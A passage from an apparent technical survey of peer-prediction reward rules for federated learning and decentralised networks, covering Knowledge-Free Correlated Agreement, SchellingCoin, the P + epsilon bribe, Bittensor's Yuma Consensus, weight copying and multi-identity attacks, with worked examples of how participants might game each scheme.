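The experiments left out the cost of training, so they show that honest clients score higher but not that the extra reward would cover that cost. They also ran for only one round, so they don't show whether clients would learn to give a shared answer over time, as many players did in Gao and colleagues' experiment with sweets.

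### What the calculation costs on a blockchain

When every client labels every photo, the contract compares each client with all the others. Witt and colleagues estimate that the work grows in proportion to

m · (n² + C),

where m is the number of photos, n the number of clients and C the number of possible labels. With 10,000 photos, 100 clients and ten labels, this is about 100 million steps. If at most two clients label each photo, the estimate falls to m · (2n + C), or 2.1 million steps.

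This saving weakens the vote, because two labels for a photo either agree or tie. In the running example, honest clients would tie on 32% of the photos in the public set, and clients would have no majority label to train on for those photos.

Goel and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a computation on Ethereum cost roughly 100 million times as much as on Amazon's cloud service. They reduced the cost of writing answers by packing up to 42 yes-or-no answers into one commitment. They also calculated quantities such as label frequencies once and reused them for all participants. With these changes, the crowdsourcing serum cost about as much to run as output agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule cost more because the contract had to track which questions two participants did not share.

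Scoring each participant against one random peer reduced the cost further. Using several random peers could cost more than using all of them, because the contract also has to compute the random draws.

In 2021, Witt and colleagues judged public blockchains too expensive for their system. Public blockchains also let anyone read the winning labels and train on them without paying a deposit. To prevent this, Witt and colleagues suggested restricting access to the blockchain, or shuffling the photos so that only participants know which label belongs to which photo.

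### The 2026 design

In *Democratizing Federated Learning*, Witt and colleagues kept the deposits as an option and moved most of the data off the blockchain. Clients store their labels on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network for sharing files. IPFS derives a file's address from its contents, so any change to the file changes the address. The client adds a salt to this address and records only the hash of the two on the blockchain, which then holds one short commitment per client instead of thousands of labels.

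The other main addition is verifiable random pairing. Someone who can predict which clients the contract will compare can arrange for that pair to collude. Goel and colleagues had generated random numbers from the time a block joined the chain and the difficulty of producing it. They assumed that the computers producing blocks would not manipulate these values, but noted that the assumption might fail if the sums at stake exceeded the reward for producing a block.

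The 2026 design uses a verifiable random function instead. An operator applies a secret key to a public input and publishes the result with a proof. Nobody without the key can predict the result, but anyone can use the proof to check that the operator calculated it correctly. The contract uses these results to choose two clients who have already committed, and then the bonus and penalty tasks on which to compare them.

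If three of ten clients collude, random pairing gives each colluder only a 22% chance of being matched with another. But random pairing cannot stop one party from registering many accounts.

Witt and colleagues describe this design as a high-level concept, without an implementation or experiments. They had not chosen a scoring rule. Correlated Agreement (CA) and the serum both require seeing all clients' reports, and CA's delta matrix takes too much computation to calculate on the fly. They also left open who would combine the clients' models, suggesting a randomly chosen participant or a majority vote.

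Storing labels off the blockchain is also difficult because a smart contract cannot open a file on IPFS. Someone has to supply the labels, with proof that they come from the committed file. A client might also commit to a file and then take it offline. Only the two selected clients have to reveal their labels, which saves work, but a majority vote needs the labels of all the other clients too.

In a later draft, Witt and colleagues chose a simpler scoring rule and wrote a proof-of-concept contract for it in Solidity, Ethereum's programming language. For the missing labels, the draft refers to "an agreed data-availability interface" without defining one. It also leaves for future work how to combine the models without a trusted coordinator, and how well the system would withstand fake accounts, censorship, missing files and leaks of clients' reports.

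The draft also leaves open whether a single sponsor or a consortium would pay the rewards. If the clients themselves made up the consortium, they would again earn no more as a group by training than by all giving the same answer.

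## Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement, 2026

The simpler scoring rule in the later blockchain draft by Witt and colleagues is Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), which they presented in May 2026. It pays clients for plain matches minus those expected by chance. They wanted to remove two faults in Correlated Agreement (CA): the organiser needs everyone's reports to estimate CA's delta matrix, and CA can pay a client in full for flipped labels.

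### What goes wrong when the organiser estimates the signs

CA rewards every pair of labels that has a positive entry in the delta matrix. To find these pairs, the organiser must count how often each combination of labels occurs. Doing this for every pair of clients takes work proportional to n²m, where n is the number of clients and m is the number of tasks. With 100 clients and 10,000 photos, there are 4,950 pairs of clients and about 50 million comparisons. KFCA needs 5 million comparisons if it compares each client with five peers.

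Most of that saving comes from sampling peers, which Lv and colleagues had already done with CA. The more important difference is timing, because CA needs a large sample of reports before the organiser knows which pairs of labels to reward. KFCA can calculate a payment from only four labels, two for a bonus task and one for each of two penalty tasks.

Witt and colleagues illustrate the other fault with two clients who have both trained and who label the same six items:

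- Client 1 reports honestly: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
- Client 2 sees the same labels but reverses them: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

Each client uses each label half the time, so chance would produce every combination with probability 0.25. In fact, the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each occur half the time, and the two matching combinations never occur. The delta matrix calculated from these reports is therefore

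| | Client 2 reports 0 | Client 2 reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 reports 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Client 1 reports 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Correlated Agreement (CA) now counts a mismatch as agreement. Both clients earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 per task, the same as if both were honest.

Whether this fault occurs depends on where the organiser gets the signs, although Witt and colleagues present it as a fault of CA in general. If the organiser knows in advance that 0 goes with 0 and 1 with 1, client 2 never scores on a bonus task, scores half the time on penalty tasks, and so loses 0.5. A single matrix estimated from all the clients would also expose a lone flipper. With nine honest clients and one flipper, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the matching entries remain positive. The flipper earns the full reward only if the organiser estimates a separate matrix for each pair of clients, as Lv and colleagues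 did in Pairwise Correlated Agreement to accommodate clients with non-IID data.

A flipper's full pay is consistent with the theorem that no strategy beats honesty under CA, because the flipper earns no more than an honest client. But a client that wants to spoil the model, perhaps because the other clients are its competitors, can do so without losing any money. In Fed-PCA, where scores also determine each client's weight in the shared model, its reversed updates would enter the model at full weight.

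### The new rule and its proof

Under KFCA, two reports score 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Client i's reward is the average, over its sampled peers j and the bonus tasks k, of

(1 if i and j match on task k) − (1 if i's report on task p matches j's report on task q),

where p and q are different penalty tasks, drawn at random for each bonus task. In one version, the reports are labels for a public unlabelled set. In the other, each model parameter is a task, and the report is +1 or −1 according to the direction in which local training moved it.

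Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement is Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with more than two labels allowed. Shnayder and colleagues analysed it in 2016 and proved the main theorem. Witt and colleagues add the argument that reports in federated learning suit the rule, and experiments to support it.

The theorem needs what Witt and colleagues call the **categorical-world condition**, which is Shnayder and colleagues' requirement that signals be categorical:

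Δ(a, a) > 0 for every label a, and Δ(a, b) < 0 whenever a and b differ.

Seeing a label must make a peer more likely to have seen the same label and less likely to have seen any other. CA's score table then contains a 1 for each exact match and a 0 everywhere else, so CA and KFCA give the same rewards. Liu and Wei noted in 2020 that CA is strictly truthful under this condition. KFCA is "knowledge-free" because it assumes the signs of the matrix instead of estimating them, so it cannot detect when that assumption is wrong.

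For the proof, let the two clients report f(a) and g(b) after seeing a and b. Their expected reward is the sum of Δ(a, b) over all pairs of signals for which f(a) = g(b). Honest clients collect the diagonal entries, which are all the positive entries in the matrix, so no pair of strategies can earn more. Two kinds of deviation earn strictly less:

- If the strategies differ, there is some signal a for which f(a) and g(a) are different. The clients then miss the positive entry Δ(a, a).
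- If both clients use the same strategy but give one report for two signals a and b, they also collect the negative entries Δ(a, b) and Δ(b, a).

The only remaining possibility is that both clients apply the same one-to-one renaming of the labels. Honest reporting is the renaming that leaves every label unchanged, and the others earn the same reward.

The proof covers only strategies that treat every task alike, because f and g depend on the signal and not on the task. Shuffling the tasks does not enforce this restriction here, because clients can recognise the photos or the numbered parameters.

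If two clients train for each task with probabilities η₁ and η₂, and guess otherwise, every entry of the delta matrix is multiplied by η₁η₂. The signs do not change, so clients still do best by honestly reporting what they have learned.

### When reports meet the condition

With two possible reports, the condition is easy to meet. Each row and column of the delta matrix sums to zero, so one positive diagonal entry fixes the signs of the other three. The condition therefore holds whenever the two clients' reports are positively correlated, which happens if both clients are usually right or both are usually wrong. In the running example with balanced labels, two clients who are each wrong 80% of the time match as often as two who are each right 80% of the time, and earn the same 0.18.

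The condition is harder to meet when there are more labels. According to Shnayder and colleagues, it holds, for example, when each client sees the true label more often than chance and its errors are spread evenly over the other labels. They thought it unlikely to hold for ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels, because many of the labels are similar. Someone who sees an "ape" will expect others to say "monkey" more often than usual.

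Witt and colleagues argue that reports will meet the condition if they are informative, the labels mean the same to every client, and clients' errors are independent given the truth. The clients in the earlier example of cats, dogs and wolves satisfied all three requirements, yet their reports failed the condition because the entry for "dog" and "wolf" was +0.049. The proof sketch assumes that no true label can make two different reports both more common than usual, but a photo of a wolf raises the chance of "wolf" from 33% to 60% and the chance of "dog" from 33% to 40%. Under KFCA, these clients therefore earn more by merging the two labels than by reporting honestly.

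When reports do not satisfy the condition, Witt and colleagues suggest clustering similar signals or reducing numbers to a few categories. Combining "dog" and "wolf" into one permitted label would restore the condition, but the model could not tell them apart. Reducing parameter changes to their signs is a better use of the idea, because it leaves only two possible reports. They also suggest smoothing the estimated matrix, but this smoothing preserves the sign of every entry, so it cannot correct wrong signs.

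### Renamed labels and the honest majority

Suppose every client in the federation calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". Two clients' reports still match whenever their honest reports would have matched, so each client earns the same reward as for honest reporting. This swap is a label permutation, and ten labels have 3,628,800 permutations, including the honest one.

No better formula could rule them out. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) explains that participants can always agree to rename their signals, and that a payment rule has no defence unless the organiser knows something about how common the signals are. Consider two federations whose clients make the same share of errors on cats and dogs:

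- In the first, 70% of the photos show cats.
- In the second, 30% of the photos show cats.

Honest clients in the first federation send reports with the same pattern as clients who swap the labels in the second, so a rule that uses only the reports must reward both groups equally. For the same reason, it must give clients who swap labels in the first federation the same reward as honest clients in the second. A rule that rewarded honesty more than swapping in the first federation would therefore reward it less in the second. An organiser who knew that most photos showed cats could tell the two federations apart, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the reports.

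*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) generalises this limit and argues that it is tolerable, because permutations "seem unnatural, risky, and require the same amount of effort as truth-telling". Clients in a federation have a further reason to avoid permutations, because any client that trains on the combined labels will find that they contradict its private data.

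A minority that renames its labels loses money. Let a fraction λ of the clients apply the same permutation while the rest report honestly. Call the average reward D when two clients follow the same convention, and M when one is honest and the other renames. With random pairing,

- an honest client earns (1 − λ)D + λM
- a renaming client earns λD + (1 − λ)M.

The difference in favour of honesty is

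(1 − 2λ) · (D − M).

D is always larger than M because renaming a label replaces a positive diagonal entry with a negative one. Honest clients therefore earn more as long as λ is below 50%. In the running example, D is 0.18 and M is −0.18. If 30% of the clients swap the two labels, honest clients earn 0.072 per photo and the others lose 0.072. Above 50%, most clients use the renamed labels, and an honest client would earn more by adopting them.

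Witt and colleagues also calculate what share of clients can be malicious before an honest client's expected reward falls to zero. With two balanced labels the limit is again 50%, but with more labels it can be much higher. If ten labels are equally common, clients are right 80% of the time and their errors are evenly spread, an honest client's expected reward stays positive until 90% of clients rename every label. However, renaming earns more than honesty from 50% onwards, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to safety.

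An honest majority also does not protect against clients who label by file name. In the running example, these clients come out ahead when they make up 26.5% of the federation.

### Comparison with the Shapley value, and a factory test

Witt and colleagues tested how closely the rewards follow the Shapley value, which credits each client with its average contribution to accuracy. They trained a network with 21,840 parameters on MNIST's handwritten digits, with ten clients and five ways of dividing the data:

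1. Every client had the same number of images and an even mix of digits.
2. Each pair of clients drew 80% of its images from two digits.
3. The clients had equal mixes but different amounts of data, with the largest datasets three times the size of the smallest.
4. The share of wrong labels rose from 0% for the first pair of clients to 20% for the last.
5. The amount of noise in the images rose in the same steps.

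The researchers calculated the exact Shapley values and rescaled each method's rewards to add up to 1. In all five cases, the spread of rewards was closer to that of the Shapley values under KFCA than under either Liu and Wei's or Lv and colleagues' version of CA. KFCA was also orders of magnitude faster than CA, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of clients when the number of peers stayed fixed.

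This is useful evidence that plain matching can reflect the quality of honest clients' data. However, the first case is an easy test, because any rule that rewards similar clients about equally will come close to the Shapley value. The clients' datasets also overlapped. In the first case, the ten clients had 10,840 images each, or 108,400 in total, but MNIST contains only 70,000. Clients that share training images will agree more often than clients with separate data. The comparison also doesn't test incentives, because no client was trying to increase its reward.

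A second test took place on a production line for printed circuit boards. Five clients trained a small network on a total of 672 photographs of the boards to judge whether a component was correctly in place or missing. KFCA scored the signs of their parameter changes, giving one client with poor data a lower reward and the other four similar rewards. Such a rule suits factories because sites often cannot pool their images or maintain a shared test set. But with about 134 images per client and a single poor contributor, the trial shows only that the method can run in a factory and identify an obviously poor contributor.

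### Private data that differ from client to client

Witt and colleagues argue that non-IID data weaken the relationship between clients' reports without reversing it. All clients start from the same global model and try to reduce the same kind of error, so training should move most parameters in the same direction for everyone.

"Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement" tests this by dividing MNIST among five clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares. One parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At 100, each client has nearly the same mix of digits, while at 0.1, most of a client's images show only a few digits. All ten pairs of clients met the categorical-world condition at each of the five values tested.

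At the harshest setting, the shared model was only 56% accurate. An honest client earned 0.039, and a client that deviated alone earned −0.039. If +1 and −1 are equally common, a reward of 0.039 means that two honest clients moved 53.9% of the parameters in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance. The reward favours honesty, but it is so small that an organiser would have to multiply payments by more than 25 to cover a training cost of 1.

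Random variation can also obscure such a small reward. If the organiser scores 1,000 bonus parameters, as Lv and colleagues did, and the parameters are independent, a guessing client's score has a standard deviation of about 0.022. That client will therefore reach an honest client's average score of 0.039 by luck in about 4% of rounds. Scoring more parameters reduces the variation, but by less than this calculation suggests if the parameters are correlated.

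A further test used DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. Witt and colleagues report that all ten pairs met the condition at settings of 0.5 and above. At 0.5, the honest reward was 0.150 and the model was right 70.2% of the time.

The rewards fall to zero when clients' knowledge does not overlap. If one client has seen only photos of type A and another only photos of type B, the first client's model labels every photo A and the second's labels every photo B. Neither label depends on the photo, so every entry of the delta matrix is zero. Witt and colleagues consider this the correct outcome, because clients with no shared knowledge cannot check each other. But it is bad for the federation, because these two clients have the most to teach each other.

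Partial overlap can be worse, because it may reward a false report. Suppose the public set contains equal numbers of cats, dogs and foxes, and only one client has ever trained on foxes. It recognises all three animals, while its peers recognise cats and dogs but call every fox a dog. The expert's reward per photo is

- 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 if it reports honestly
- 1 − 5/9 = 0.44 if it calls every fox a dog too.

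The first figure in each line is the chance of a match on the same photo, and the second is the chance on different photos. The expert earns a higher reward by hiding what only it knows. The condition fails here because the expert's "fox" and its peers' "dog" occur together more often than they would by chance. Differences in private data can therefore reverse the incentive when there are more than two labels, but Witt and colleagues' MNIST test scored models mainly at the level where reports are binary. CA would give both of the expert's strategies the same reward because it counts "fox" and "dog" as agreeing.

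### Language-model adapters

The largest experiment applied KFCA to language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Clients trained adapters instead of the full models. An adapter keeps each large table of parameters fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner, trainable tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of width 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. Each client sent its adapter changes, and KFCA used only their signs.

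Witt and colleagues used the four winning configurations, as of January 2026, from FlowerTune, a public leaderboard for federated fine-tuning. These covered general language, finance, medicine and programming. Training lasted ten rounds, and the delta matrices met the categorical-world condition in every round for all four configurations.

They then replaced a client's honest update with various false ones and scored each against an honest client from the same round.

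| Update submitted | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest | about 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the domain |
| All zeros, or random noise | about 0 |
| Honest with every sign reversed | about −0.37 to −0.46 |
| An old update | between zero and the honest reward, and lower the older it was |
| Honest for 75% of parameters, random for the rest | about half the honest reward |

No false update earned more than the honest one. The results for zeros and noise matched the theory's predictions. Updates with reversed signs lost money, whereas Correlated Agreement with a separate matrix for each pair would have paid them in full.

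Some of the figures do not fit the payment formula, though. With only two possible reports, flipping every sign turns each match into a mismatch, which should exactly negate the reward. In a domain where honest clients earn 0.21, a client that flips every sign should earn −0.21, which is outside the range in the table. A client that is honest about a random 75% of its parameters should earn 75% of the honest reward, not half. The ranking of the strategies is more trustworthy than the exact amounts.

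The conditions were also favourable, as every client had the same amount of data, drawn from the same distribution. The tests did not cover the non-IID case. Only two clients took part in each round, out of 20 in three of the domains and ten in programming. With two participants, there is no honest majority to rely on. If one submits noise, the other earns nothing for its work in that round.

None of the false updates involved collusion. Two clients could agree on a sign for each numbered parameter and earn 0.5, more than the honest reward in any of the four domains. If a larger federation paired its clients at random and honest pairs earned 0.21, colluding clients would earn more than honest ones once they made up about 30% of the federation. If honest pairs earned 0.45, the colluders would need to make up about 47%.

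The group would also be hard to notice. KFCA ignores the size of each change, so the group's members could make their changes so small that they barely affected the shared model. For the same reason, a saboteur could report honest signs but multiply every change by 100 and still collect the full reward.

### Replaying old updates

The rewards for old updates matter most to a free-rider, because an old update requires no new training. Witt and colleagues tested updates two to five rounds old, and a client that resubmitted its first update in every later round. The rewards fell steadily with age, and the first-round update earned the least. They conclude that KFCA removes any rational reason to manipulate reports, since honesty always earned the most.

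That conclusion leaves out the cost of training. Let h be the honest reward, r the reward for a replayed update, c the cost of training for one round, and M the factor by which the organiser multiplies all payments. Replaying is worthwhile when

M · (h − r) < c,

that is, when the client loses less in reward than it saves in training. Suppose h is 0.30, r is 0.20, c is 0.15 and M is 1. A client that sends random noise gives up 0.30 to save 0.15, so it does better to train. A client that replays an old update gives up only 0.10 for the same saving, so it does better not to train.

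The organiser can restore the incentive by raising M above 1.5, three times the level that was enough against random noise. At M = 1.5, however, a client that replays an update collects 0.30 per round without training. In general, the closer the reward for a replayed update is to the reward for an honest one, the more the organiser has to pay everyone.

Some replays in the test save little work. A client that always submits its update from two rounds ago still has to train in every round. One that submits its first update forever avoids almost all of the training, but its reward falls as the update ages. The practical strategy is in between, such as training every fifth round and reusing the result for the next four. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) considers a similar threat from dynamic free-riders, who train honestly at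 first and then stop.

"Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement" also lists a replay that requires no training, which Lin and colleagues described in 2019 as the delta weights attack. The free-rider submits the last change in the global model. The scale of this change does not matter, because KFCA uses only its signs. The adapter tests did not include this attack. It would probably earn more than the replays they did include, because the submitted change is only one round old and averages out some of the noise in individual updates.

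An organiser could remove this reward by treating the last global update as a known low-effort signal and choosing penalty parameters that moved in the same direction as the bonus parameter in that update. A client that resubmitted its own old update would still earn something if that update contained information about the current round that the last global update did not.

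## Agreement rewards in open networks, 2014 to 2026

Most of the federated designs so far assume a fixed list of clients. In an open network, anyone can join, one person can hold many accounts, and the payments are worth real money. Blockchain developers began considering agreement rewards under these conditions in 2014, for a simpler purpose than training models. They wanted to supply a smart contract with a fact about the outside world, such as the price of a currency.

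### SchellingCoin

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed paying people to report such facts. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a protocol with three steps:

1. Each user submits a hash of the price combined with their own address.
2. In the next block of the chain, users reveal their prices, and the contract discards any that do not match the earlier hash.
3. The contract sorts the remaining prices and pays a fixed reward to everyone whose price lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

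Including the address prevents a user from profiting by duplicating someone else's hash, a trick that the 2021 federated protocol left open.

The name SchellingCoin refers to Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, the choice that stands out to people who want to match each other but cannot communicate. Most people asked to pick the same number from a list of eight choose 100,000 over numbers like 76,241. Buterin argued that the truth is the strongest focal point. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which applies the idea to scoring language models, treats Buterin's claim as a design assumption and says that this assumption does not establish a truthful equilibrium.

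The assumption is reasonable for a currency price, which anyone can look up with almost no effort. It is weaker for a label that a client can obtain only by training a model, because finding the truth then takes more work than finding other possible focal points.

Buterin left the problem of multiple identities to another mechanism, and recognised that anyone with over half the votes could set the median. In theory, even a group with 1% could announce a false value and offer a tiny reward for reporting it, which would make the false value the more attractive focal point. Buterin dismissed this as absurd in practice because so many people would have to change their answers together.

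### A bribe that need never be paid

A year later, *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) described a more serious version, devised by Andrew Miller. Users vote 0 or 1 on whether something is true, and those in the majority earn P. Suppose the correct answer is 0. An attacker promises to pay P + ε, slightly more than the reward, to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0. A smart contract can hold the money, so voters have no reason to doubt the promise.

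| | You vote 0 (correct) | You vote 1 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes 0 | P | P + ε |
| Majority votes 1 | 0 | P |

Voting 1 pays more in both rows, so voters who care only about money all vote 1, whatever they expect the others to do. The majority is then 1, and the attacker owes nothing.

The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible. With 101 voters and a reward of $10, at most 50 people can vote 1 and still be in the minority, so the attacker must set aside just over $500. Buterin's preferred remedy, which came from Paul Sztorc, was to make voters put down large deposits and take more from the minority when the vote was closer. If a minority voter stands to lose $1,000, the bribe must exceed $1,010 and the attacker must set aside over $50,000, but the attacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

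Subtracting chance agreement does not remove the problem. In the running example, honest clients earn 0.18 per photo, or 0.08 after a training cost of 0.1. Suppose a competitor promises 0.09 per photo to any client that always answers A, payable only if fewer than half of the clients do so. While the promise applies, answering A earns 0.09 and training earns at most 0.08. Once half of the clients answer A, an honest client's expected reward falls to 0.09 or less, which is below the training cost. Each client therefore does better by always answering A, however many others do so. If they all do, the competitor spoils the shared model and owes nothing.

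Adding more participants may not protect a network against bribery. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman showed that bribing the miners who secure a blockchain costs less than an earlier estimate suggested. A small miner's choice hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others, so a small bribe may be enough. Buterin noted that Bitcoin had survived despite being vulnerable to conditional bribes, perhaps because enough of its participants were not purely self-interested.

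### Yuma Consensus

Bittensor is a large open network in which payments for AI work depend partly on agreement among participants. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), its token, TAO, had a total market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026. The network had 128 active subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting protein structures. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. Miners and validators each receive 41% of the subnet's newly issued tokens, and the subnet's owner receives the other 18%.

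The blockchain cannot judge the work, so it combines the validators' scores by a procedure that Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out. Validators have influence in proportion to their stake, the tokens that they and their backers have committed. The procedure has six steps:

1. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners, giving more to those whose work it rates highly.
2. For each miner, the chain finds the consensus weight, the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake reached or exceeded.
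3. It cuts any weight above the consensus down to that level.
4. It adds up each miner's remaining weights, multiplied by the validators' stakes, and pays miners in proportion to these totals.
5. It gives each validator a bond in each miner, in proportion to the validator's stake times its weight for that miner, and averages the bonds over time. A setting determines how far excess weight counts here.
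6. It pays each validator the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's share of the miners' pay.

Suppose three validators score miners X and Y, and validator 3 favours X because it secretly owns that miner. The consensus weights are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. The figures in the last column apply when scores stay steady and bonds are calculated without any weight above the consensus.

| Validator | Share of stake | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Share of validators' pay |
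|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.9% |
| 2 | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 19.7% |

Validator 3 loses pay for its favouritism. But validator 1 earns the most per token because its weights equal the consensus, and it would earn the same if it had simply copied those weights.

Yuma Consensus is therefore a form of output agreement, with votes weighted by stake and no correction for agreement by chance. If all validators gave every miner the same weight without looking at any work, the chain would cut none of those weights and each validator would earn its full share. The total reward for validators is fixed, so honest scoring cannot earn them more tokens as a group. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) counters that validators want to protect the value of the tokens they hold. This is more persuasive for large holders, because a validator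 with 1% of the tokens bears only 1% of any fall in their value, but by not scoring it saves everything it would have spent on that work.

Two other networks have similar rules. *PolyLink* (2025) describes a contract that takes part of a validator's stake if its score is too far from the median. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), validators earn more the closer their scores are to the stake-weighted consensus. Under both rules, a validator that notices a fault the others have missed loses money by reporting it.

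Bittensor describes its procedure as resilient when honest participants hold a majority of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined how stake was divided among validators and miners in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI network, but their figures come from public records. The data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the concentration may have changed since.

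Lui and Sun also found that validators' pay had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, which is unsurprising because the formula multiplies by stake, but only about 0.5 with their closeness to the consensus. More worryingly, miners' pay had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with the trust score validators gave them. Their pay also had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with their stake, although this might partly reflect successful miners staking what they had earned.

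### Copying the consensus

Scoring miners takes computing power, and Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the scores must be public so that everyone can check the payments. A validator can therefore skip the work and copy other validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers submitted the stake-weighted median of the published scores. They earned more per token than honest validators, whose judgements sometimes differed from the consensus. In the example above, a small validator that copied the consensus would earn 11% more per token than validator 2.

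Bittensor responded by delaying publication. Validators submit encrypted weights, which the system automatically unlocks after a set period, so a copier sees only old scores. Version 3.0 of this commit-and-reveal scheme launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. Bittensor acknowledges that the delay fails if miners' rankings hardly change, because old scores are still accurate. Scores may therefore be easy to copy in a subnet with a few reliably good miners.

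Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, tested the idea in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), using a simulation based on real weights and stakes from 30 subnets. It added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake in each subnet and tried delays of up to about 23 hours. The copier's pay per token fell below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but stayed at or above it on the other 10 at every delay tested.

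Copying remained worthwhile even on the 20 subnets. A token holder that stops validating can lend its stake to another validator, which by default keeps 18% of the earnings. Lending therefore pays more than copying only if the copier earns less than 82% of the median, which did not happen on any of the 30 subnets. The comparison also left out the cost of honest scoring. If scoring costs more than 5% of the median pay, a copier that earns 95% of the median makes more than an honest validator after costs.

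Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners, which may lose their place in the subnet before their scores count. Neither Lui and Sun's study nor Opentensor's simulation shows how many validators copy now, because the first measured the concentration of stake but not copying, and the second predates the current scheme.

### Verifiers who are tempted not to verify

The copying problem is one case of the verifier's dilemma. Checking work takes effort, and if nearly all of it is sound, a verifier that approves everything will nearly always be right. For tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as summarising a text, Opentensor proposed paying validators by peer prediction. It outlined two versions, one based on Miller and colleagues' forecasts and the other on bonus and penalty tasks, with each miner as a task. The printed forecast formula in the first version divides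 one validator's overall probability of a score by the other's, but the numerator should be the probability of both scores occurring together.

Under the second version, verifiers earn nothing by approving everything, but the reward for checking shrinks as miners submit less faulty work. Suppose honest verifiers make no mistakes and 1% of the work is faulty. An honest verifier then earns 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 per check under the match-minus-chance score. If a check costs 0.1, the organiser must multiply payments by more than five. If only 0.1% of the work is faulty, the organiser must multiply them by more than 50.

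An organiser could plant faulty work to keep verifiers alert. Raising the faulty share to 10% would increase the reward to 0.18 per check. Opentensor suggested a similar scheme in which validators occasionally receive work of known quality and face larger penalties for errors when these tests are rarer. This is a form of spot check, which requires someone to supply the known answers.

Treating miners as tasks creates a further difficulty because validators can tell them apart. A validator that gives every miner last week's score will agree with its peers more often on the same miner than on different ones, so it earns a reward without doing any work. The organiser could prevent this by choosing penalty miners that had the same score last week as the bonus miner, so that validators earn money only for noticing what has changed.

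### One operator with many identities

Random pairing protects a federation only if different identities belong to different people. Suppose 99 honest clients each have one identity and an operator registers k. When the contract pairs one of the operator's identities at random, the chance that its peer also belongs to the operator is

(k − 1) / (98 + k).

The operator does no training and chooses each photo's label from its file name. Under the match-minus-chance score, it earns 0.5 per photo when two of its own identities are paired and an average of zero otherwise. The table gives average rewards per photo before costs.

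| Identities | Chance of meeting itself | Reward per identity | Operator's total | Reward per honest client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 37 | 26.7% | 0.13 | 4.93 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 25 | 0.09 |

The operator needs 37 identities before each one earns more than an honest client, in line with the earlier threshold of 26.5%. But the operator cares about its total reward, which exceeds an honest client's with only seven identities. At first, the total rises almost with the square of k, because each new identity earns money and makes the existing ones more likely to meet one another.

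Operators that train honestly still have an incentive to register more than once. An operator that trains one model and submits its labels under ten identities earns 2.07 per photo in total, over 11 times the normal reward, for the same training cost.

A deposit makes each identity more expensive only by the interest lost while the money is locked up, because the contract cannot take the deposit for wrong labels. Suppose honest clients normally earn $18 a month and each identity requires a $1,000 deposit. At 5% annual interest, the deposit costs about $4 a month per identity. The file-name operator breaks even with ten identities. With 20, it earns $161 a month at a cost of $83. An honest client with one identity also loses this $4, which is almost a quarter of its earnings.

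Weighting by stake is more effective. If the contract chooses peers in proportion to their stake, an operator with 10% of the stake is its own peer at most 10% of the time, however many identities it has. But where a few wallets hold most of the stake, as Lui and Sun found, their owners can be their own peers very often. Lui and Sun proposed capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. An owner could avoid this cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, so the cap would again reward owners for having multiple identities.

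Permissioned membership solves the problem more directly. If ten hospitals verify one another's identities and each has one account, no hospital can be matched with itself. But someone must decide who may join, and two real hospitals can still collude.

### Members who fund one another's rewards

A small group of this kind may have no outside sponsor. *Decentralized Information Elicitation Without Verification* (2026) analyses groups whose members first decide how much money to contribute to a common pot and then how much effort to put into a shared question. The group's answer is the majority vote. The paper compares two ways of dividing the pot, equal shares and output agreement. Under output agreement, a member receives money only if its answer matches a reference answer from the other members.

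Output agreement produced more accurate group answers at equilibrium than equal shares did. With equal shares, a member's payment does not depend on its work, so its main reason to work is to improve the group's answer. Under this rule, members above a certain level of ability could put in less effort as their ability increased. When effort was expensive, smaller groups were more accurate because fewer members relied on others' work.

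These results give some support to the 2021 federated design, which funded rewards from clients' deposits. But clients who all give the same answer without doing the work still get back all the deposits.

### Testing the updates themselves

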